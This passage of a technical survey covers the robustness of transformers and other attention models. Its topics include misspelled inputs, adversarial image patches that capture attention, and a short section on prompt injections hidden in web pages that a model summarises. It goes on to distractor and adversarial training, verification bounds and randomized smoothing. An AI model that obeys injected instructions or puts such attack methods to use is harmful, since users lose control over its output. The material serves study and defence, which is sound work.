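Restoring attention alone made three of the models significantly worse (all except Mistral). Together, the pieces of a misspelled word still partly indicate the original word, and the model may need to attend to them more than usual to identify it. The intervention also combines attention and content in a way that never occurred in training, which may itself do harm.

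Once the embeddings were correct, also restoring attention improved results in Llama, Mistral and Gemma but worsened them in Qwen. Attention therefore seems to have some effect of its own, but these figures are imprecise. In Llama, the increase from 56% to 71% is about five problems out of 100. Qwen's percentages look extreme because it had lost only 14 points.

Another experiment separates the two causes better, using problems from GSM-IC, the benchmark in which each problem contains one irrelevant sentence. Misspelling text needed to solve the problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. Misspelling an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence also diverted attention, but it lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ordinary misspellings seem to lower accuracy mainly by damaging necessary words, and the shift in attention seems to be mostly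 a side effect.

A larger shift in attention could still be harmful. A random typo moves attention by a few percentage points, but an attacker can try to move nearly all of it. The clearest tests of such attacks use images.

### Damaged and adversarial image patches

A vision transformer's tokens are image patches. It typically cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most comparisons are with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels using learned weights that stay the same for every image. *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (Zhao, Jia and Koltun, 2020) concluded early on that self-attention may make image networks considerably more robust. However, each position in its networks could attend only to a small area around it, while standard vision transformers attend to the whole image.

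Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a transformer, DeiT-small, with a convolutional network, ResNet50. The comparison was unusually fair because the two models had similar sizes and accuracy and were trained with the same settings. The researchers altered some of the patches in images that both models classified correctly, using either natural corruptions such as noise or patterns optimised to cause an error. The table shows how often each model then misclassified the images.

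| Altered patches, out of 196 | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160, natural corruption | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer was about twice as robust as ResNet to natural corruption but about half as robust to a single adversarial patch. A smaller pair of models showed the same reversal. Attention can give less weight to a naturally corrupted patch, as Gu and colleagues saw in DeiT's attention maps. ResNet's fixed weights process a corrupted patch like any other, but they also prevent a patch's content from increasing its own influence. A transformer lacks this protection, so an attacker can design a patch that attracts attention.

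Results from other architectures support this explanation. MLP-Mixer also divides images into patches but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

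The patch also works better when it lines up with the transformer's grid of input patches. When the researchers placed it at random, so that it could overlap several of them, its success against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes this dependence on alignment as a general limitation of earlier attacks on vision transformers. An attacker who puts a printed pattern in front of a camera can't control the alignment precisely, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the danger of such attacks.

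### One key that matches every query

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how one patch can draw attention from the whole image. Suppose an attacker changes one key by Δk. The score of query qᵢ with that key then changes by qᵢ · Δk / √dₖ. If q̄ is the average query, we can split this into

q̄ · Δk / √dₖ + (qᵢ − q̄) · Δk / √dₖ

The first term is the same for every query. If the queries point evenly in all directions, q̄ is close to zero and this term disappears. The sparsity theorem of Hsieh and colleagues essentially assumes this case. If the queries cluster together, q̄ is large, and moving the key towards the cluster raises its score with all of them.

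In an invented example, 197 tokens (196 patches and one token that collects evidence for the classification) each start with 0.5% of the weight, dₖ = 64, q̄/√dₖ has length 0.6, and Δk has length 10. If Δk points in a random direction, the shared term is typically about 10/√64 × 0.6 = 0.75 in size, which either raises the patch's weight to about 1.1% at most positions or lowers it. An attacker can choose the direction, and a Δk of the same length that points along q̄ makes the shared term 6. By the weight formula given earlier, this raises the patch's weight to about 67% for an average query.

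Lovisotto and colleagues found conditions in trained models that favour this attack. The inputs to attention are usually not centred on zero, which separates queries and keys into clusters. Training also produces large query-key matrices, which amplify small changes. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the largest amplification factor was 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

A standard attack follows the gradient of the classification error. In more than half of the cases the researchers examined, the part of this gradient that passes through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values, because softmax weights change little when they are already close to 0 or 1. The attack therefore mainly changes what the patch contributes rather than how much attention it receives. The researchers added a second goal of directly raising the patch's attention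 scores. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images with one patch in the top left corner.

| Model | No patch | Standard attack | Attack that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch covered only 0.5% of the image, or 0.17% of the larger images. The standard attack already caused most of the errors, so these results don't show that captured attention is the main cause. They also complicate Gu and colleagues' explanation, because Gu and colleagues also used a standard attack. The comparison with ResNet50 is less fair here, since the models were trained differently and a patch in the corner affects a convolutional network less than one in the centre. But DeiT was also more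 vulnerable when Gu and colleagues tried different positions.

Object detection provides better evidence that captured attention can cause errors. DETR uses a convolutional network to process the image and a transformer to find the objects in it. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked it with a patch designed only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer. In one version of DETR, this lowered the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, while a standard attack lowered it only to 31.8. The researchers excluded objects that largely overlapped the patch from the score, so the model was missing objects elsewhere in the image.

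The patch must also have changed the values, so this test doesn't isolate attention completely. On the simplest version of DETR, targeting attention alone did no better than the standard attack when the patches were smaller. The test used 100 images.

### Smoother attention and weaker attacks

If captured attention causes the errors, limiting the weight one patch can get should help. Gu and colleagues did this by raising the softmax temperature, which narrows the differences between scores. In the invented example above, a temperature of 2 would cut the adversarial patch's weight from 67% to about 9%. They report that raising the temperature made vision transformers more robust to adversarial patches and rarely lowered accuracy on clean images. It had little effect on Swin, which already limits attention to local windows.

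Raising the temperature is the opposite of the remedy for dispersion, which is to lower it. A lower temperature gives more attention to the highest-scoring token, so it would also strengthen a single adversarial token with a high score. A model can tolerate a higher temperature on an image with 196 patches, but the same change would make dispersion much worse in a language model processing a million tokens.

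Whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust also depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* summarises several studies in which vision transformers withstood small changes to the whole image better than convolutional networks did. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attributes the ranking to how densely the attack covers a patch and how strongly it changes the patch. Small changes everywhere may not give any single key a much higher attention score than the others, whereas an attacker with full control of one patch can change its key substantially.

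The strength of the changes can't be the whole explanation, though. Even when Gu and colleagues made the changes within one patch too small for people to see, the attack fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet18 only 2.9%. Concentrating the changes in one token also seems to matter.

### Instructions hidden in data

A prompt injection can hide an instruction in a web page that the model has to summarise. The model reads the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens. It computes queries, keys and values for both with the same learned matrices, and the attention formula doesn't account for who wrote each token. Developers can mark where outside data begins and train the model not to follow instructions inside it, but this protection depends on learned scores and representations, and an attacker can try to word the instruction to resemble a genuine request.

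Low attention weights can't fully prevent prompt injection. To summarise a page, a model has to process any instruction on it as part of the text without obeying it. An injection may therefore succeed without capturing an unusual share of attention. Unlike hidden state poisoning in state space models, it also doesn't need to erase anything. In tests by Le Mercier and colleagues, both Llama transformers sometimes carried out injected instructions that had no trigger in front of them.

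A detector could monitor how much attention the model gives to outside data while it writes its answer, but it could miss some of that data's influence. An injected instruction could presumably affect the answer indirectly through other tokens, as irrelevant text did in the models that Kukreja and colleagues studied.

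## Training and verifying models against unwanted tokens

Developers can train a model on inputs that contain unwanted tokens. Training on typical distractors should improve average behaviour, and training on attacks should make similar attacks fail more often, but neither rules out harmful inputs that nobody tried. Verification can rule out such inputs within a precisely defined set of changes, though so far mostly for small models.

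### Training with distractors

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B to answer questions when given a passage that may be irrelevant. Before this training, the model correctly answered who plays Jason on *General Hospital* without a passage, but answered incorrectly when given one about an actor named Jason who plays a character called Cooper.

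Each training example consists of a passage r, a question q and the correct answer a. The passage is the top search result, a low-ranked result or a result for some other question, with equal probability. The loss is the usual one for language models:

loss = −log p(a | r, q)

The correct answer is the same whichever passage the model receives, so the model gets the lowest loss by using passages that help and ignoring the others. If an irrelevant passage cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61, and training pushes the probability back up. This requires no attention term in the loss and no label marking the passage as irrelevant.

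The researchers used at most 1,000 questions per dataset and compared three versions of the model. The table shows each version's scores on 500 questions from each dataset. When given no passage, the version trained without passages scored 34.1 on Natural Questions, 42.2 on 2WikiMQA and 69.8 on StrategyQA.

| Dataset | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained with top results | Trained with the mixture |
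|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| Natural Questions | top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 2WikiMQA | random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| StrategyQA | random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| StrategyQA | top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |

Random passages did almost no harm to the model trained with the mixture, and it still used helpful ones. The only loss from random passages was 0.6 points on Natural Questions, which is no larger than the variation between training runs. Training with top results alone made random passages more harmful on 2WikiMQA, presumably because the model had learned to rely on whatever it received.

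However, the version trained without passages lost only 2 to 3 points to random passages, so there was little loss to recover. The paper's larger losses, about 14 points on average over five datasets, came from an untrained model whose prompt contained worked examples with passages. Some of those losses occurred because the model never reached an answer, not because it relied on the wrong text. On 2WikiMQA, this happened in 37% of attempts with random passages, usually because the model got stuck in a loop.

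Filtering out passages had a bigger drawback than training. Yoran and colleagues also used a second model to check whether the passage supported the answer. If it didn't, they used the answer the model gave without a passage. This removed the harm from random passages. But with top results, it lowered the untrained model's score on 2WikiMQA from 56.0 to 39.9, erasing most of the gain from the passages.

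To test the models on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained them on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested them on Bamboogle and Fermi, which asks for rough estimates. With random passages, the model trained with the mixture scored 43.6 on Bamboogle and 27.6 on Fermi, against 29.8 and 25.3 for the model trained without passages. With top results on Fermi, however, the model trained with the mixture scored slightly lower (29.2 against 31.3), so this training may have made it somewhat worse at using helpful context. The Bamboogle and Fermi test sets have only 120 and 286 questions, respectively.

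The questions were new, but the distractors were again search results and random passages, so we can't tell whether this training would help against pseudo-words, misspellings or a sentence written to mislead. The more recent GSM-DC experiments by Yang and colleagues have the same limitation, because their training and test distractors came from the same templates.

### Training against the worst change

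Adversarial training uses the most harmful change it can find instead of a typical distractor. It looks for parameters θ that solve

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(x + r, y; θ) ]

where L is the loss, x the input, y the correct answer, r the change and ε the limit on its size. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it.

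Finding the exact maximum at every training step would take too long. For a small change, the loss is approximately L(x) + g · r, where g is its gradient with respect to the input. The most harmful r then points along g:

r = ε g / ‖g‖

This raises the loss by about ε‖g‖, so adversarial training roughly amounts to penalizing the gradient's length. Bouri and Saoud also trained their robust LSTMs with a penalty on sensitivity to the input.

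A word can't change by a small amount, so researchers usually add a small perturbation r to its embedding. The result rarely matches the embedding of a real word. One variant therefore limits r to combinations of the directions from the word's embedding towards those of other words in the vocabulary.

Kitada and Iyatomi added r to the attention scores instead. In "great film Tuesday", the scores were 3, 1 and 0, and the output was 0.80. If ε = 1 and a higher output means a lower loss, the formula lowers the score of "great" by 0.82 and raises the other two by 0.45 and 0.37, which reduces the output to 0.51. Training then adjusts the model to answer correctly even with these changed scores, for example by widening the gap between the original score of "great" and the other two.

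The 2021 study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered only bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on top. The table gives F1 scores for two sets of film reviews and accuracy on artificial questions that require two facts.

| Change during training | SST | IMDB | Two-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 88.8% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial, on embeddings | 79.6% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
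| Random, on attention scores | 81.9% | 89.8% | 80.6% |
| Adversarial, on attention scores | 81.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |

Random noise helped nearly as much as adversarial changes, so most of the improvement probably comes from training with noise of any kind. The scores are also for unaltered text, so they don't measure whether the models became better at resisting attacks.

In *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured resistance to an attack called BAE. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with attention weights drawn at random from a learned distribution. The average share of attacks that failed over five tasks rose from 29.6% to 32.4%, so about two-thirds still succeeded. The share rose from 13.9% to 25.7% on SST-2 (sentiment) but fell from 48.8% to 42.8% on QQP (duplicate questions).

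Any such result holds only for the attacks the researchers tried, and a model can overfit to the attack used in training, as Mega did in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

### Carrying an interval through one attention head

A verifier computes a lower bound on how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest competing score across a set of permitted inputs. If the bound is above zero, no input in the set can change the answer. A bound below zero is inconclusive, because the true margin may still be positive for every input.

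An attention head with two tokens shows where the looseness comes from. Each token is a single number that serves as its own query and key. The first token, x, is normally 2 but can vary between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second is always 1. Their values are +1 and −1, respectively, and a positive output is correct.

For the first token's query, the first token's score is x² and the second's is x. At x = 2 the scores are 4 and 2, and the output is 0.76. The first score exceeds the second by x² − x, which is at least 0.75 over the whole range, so the output never falls below 0.36.

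Interval arithmetic, the simplest verification method, puts the first score between 2.25 and 6.25 and the second between 1.5 and 2.5. The smallest lead then seems to be 2.25 − 2.5 = −0.25, which gives an output of −0.12. But this calculation ignores that both scores use the same query, which would have to be 1.5 in one score and 2.5 in the other to produce that lead.

Bounding each operation in softmax separately loosens the bound further. The exponentials lie between 9.5 and 518 for the first token and between 4.5 and 12.2 for the second. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives the first token a weight of at least 9.5/530 ≈ 0.02. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives the second a weight of at most 12.2/14 ≈ 0.87. Combining these two weights gives a lower bound of −0.85 on the output, even though they don't sum to one.

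A better method expresses each bound as a linear function of the input. If a query q is at least l and a key k is at least l′, then (q − l)(k − l′) can't be negative, so

qk ≥ l′q + lk − ll′

In the example, this gives x² ≥ 3x − 2.25. The lead is then at least 2x − 2.25, whose lowest value is 0.75. This bound is exact because x appears in both scores and partly cancels.

Zonotopes, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic, also track which values depend on the same uncertain quantity. The method writes x as 2 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, and carries e through the calculation. The square becomes 4 + 2e + 0.25e², and the method replaces the last term with its range, 0 to 0.25. The table compares the methods, with softmax applied exactly in every row except the last.

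| Method | Smallest lead | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Zonotope | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Intervals for the scores | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Intervals for every operation | −0.25 | −0.85 |

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the best bound that score intervals alone allow, for any number of tokens. This bound always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. In this example it is −0.12, so even a perfect treatment of softmax would not certify the head without information about how the scores depend on one another.

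*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty of finding the exact worst case comes from the product of query and key. If the query can vary and each entry of a token has its own interval, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. If the query is fixed, or each token has a list of permitted replacements, an efficient exact solution exists. But this result concerns a single head, and after the first layer the inputs are no longer a short list of known vectors.

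The methods also differ in how fast their error shrinks as the range of x narrows. If x varies by ρ on either side of 2, intervals underestimate the smallest lead by 2ρ, while the zonotope underestimates it by ρ². The smallest lead falls by about 3ρ, so intervals overstate the fall by about two-thirds however small ρ is, while the zonotope's relative error approaches zero as ρ does.

### What verifiers have certified

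*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers, based on linear bounds. The researchers trained sentiment classifiers from scratch with one to three layers and four heads per layer, and simplified the normalisation layers to make verification easier. They did not attempt BERT because the bounds would have been too loose.

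An attacker could move one word's embedding in any direction, up to a set distance. The verifier computed the largest distance at which the classification provably stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the classification. The table gives averages over ten correctly classified test sentences.

| Dataset | Layers | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
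|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Linear bounds certified far larger distances than interval bounds, but the certified distance on Yelp still fell by 85% between one-layer and three-layer models. The distance to the nearest harmful word barely changed, so most of this fall probably comes from looser bounds rather than a more fragile model. A certified distance of 0.072 may also be too small to reach any other word, in which case the certificate covers no real word replacements. Shi and colleagues report distances rather than the share of sentences certified for a fixed set of changes.

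*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) uses an extended form of zonotope and reports certified distances 28 times as large as the previous best. It was also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker could replace every word with any of its synonyms. A text with 20 replaceable words and three synonyms for each has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible versions. The paper reports a high success rate on texts where checking each version would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

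Later work has mostly tightened the bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved the softmax bounds for small image networks and a sentiment transformer. Vertex-Softmax certified more inputs than earlier methods on small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest certified distance in models that, like BERT, consist only of an encoder.

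Ataei tested every head of GPT-2 small, a much larger model, but only one at a time. On every head, his bounds were tighter than those of two widely used linear methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. His bounds limit how far one head's output can move when its input tokens change slightly, but they don't show whether the whole model's next word stays the same.

Depth remains a serious obstacle to verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to prove that findings about a four-layer artificial transformer on one input also hold for nearby inputs. For changes of up to 0.005, propagating zonotopes layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. For changes of up to 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

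The paper's alternative approximates all preceding layers with a single linear function and recovers the lost cases. But it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled inputs. An unsampled input could have a larger error, so this step provides evidence rather than a proof.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original model, without following the computation through the layers. The new classifier deletes each token of the input at random with probability p, runs the original model on the remaining tokens, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer.

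Suppose an attacker inserts k tokens. With probability pᵏ, the random deletions remove all of them, and what remains is distributed exactly as it would be for the original text. If the correct answer had a share A of the votes before the attack, its new share is therefore at least pᵏA. Similar reasoning gives the other two rows:

| Attack on k tokens | Lowest possible new share |
|---|---|
| Insertion | pᵏA |
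| Replacement | A − (1 − pᵏ) |
| Deletion | 1 − (1 − A)/pᵏ |

With two possible answers, the correct one still wins if its new share is above one half. The next table shows the original share it needs when p = 0.9.

| Tokens attacked | Insertion | Replacement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 77.1% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 96.9% | 73.4% |
| 7 | impossible | impossible | 76.1% |

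The guarantee covers any tokens in any positions, including ones chosen with full knowledge of the model. It is probabilistic, as Ataei notes, because the vote shares come from a finite sample. Researchers can make the chance of a false certificate as small as they like by sampling more.

However, the model then has to classify text with 90% of its tokens missing. Of the nine words in "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", about one would remain on average, and it might be an uninformative word like "the". Smoothing therefore suits long texts that repeat the same evidence, and works badly when the answer depends on one word. Deleting fewer tokens preserves accuracy but weakens the guarantee. At p = 0.5, these bounds can't certify even a single replacement.

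The guarantee also covers replacements that change the text's meaning. If an attacker changes "rude" to "polite" and "cold" to "delicious", the correct answer changes too, and a classifier certified against two replacements will provably get it wrong. Certificates based on synonym lists avoid most of this problem if the lists are good.

### Certified LSTMs and certified transformers

Recurrent models are easier to verify in one respect, because each state depends only on the previous state and the current token. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) certify LSTMs against combinations of user-specified changes, such as replacing some words with synonyms and duplicating others. They also train LSTMs to be easier to certify and report high certified accuracy.

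Recurrent models are easier to verify because a verifier can merge edits that lead to the same point in the text. Deleting up to three tokens from a text of 100 can produce 166,751 versions. For a recurrent model, a verifier can store one set of possible states for each position and number of deletions so far, or about 400 sets in total. In a transformer, a deletion shifts the position of every later token and removes a term from every softmax that included the deleted token. A verifier therefore can't merge the versions as easily.

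According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), verifiers for transformers mainly covered changes to embeddings, which represent word replacements but not insertions, deletions or swaps. The LSTM method covered all of these but worked only on recursive models. Judging by its title, the paper may close this gap by rewriting a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network.

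The published certificates don't settle whether attention or recurrence is more robust, because they mostly cover different changes to the input, and a larger certified set may only mean that the architecture is easier to analyse. Randomized smoothing would allow a fairer comparison because its proof is the same for an LSTM, Mamba or a transformer. Researchers could train each on the same text with the same random deletions and compare how many test inputs they can certify for each, although this would compare the smoothed classifiers rather than the original models.
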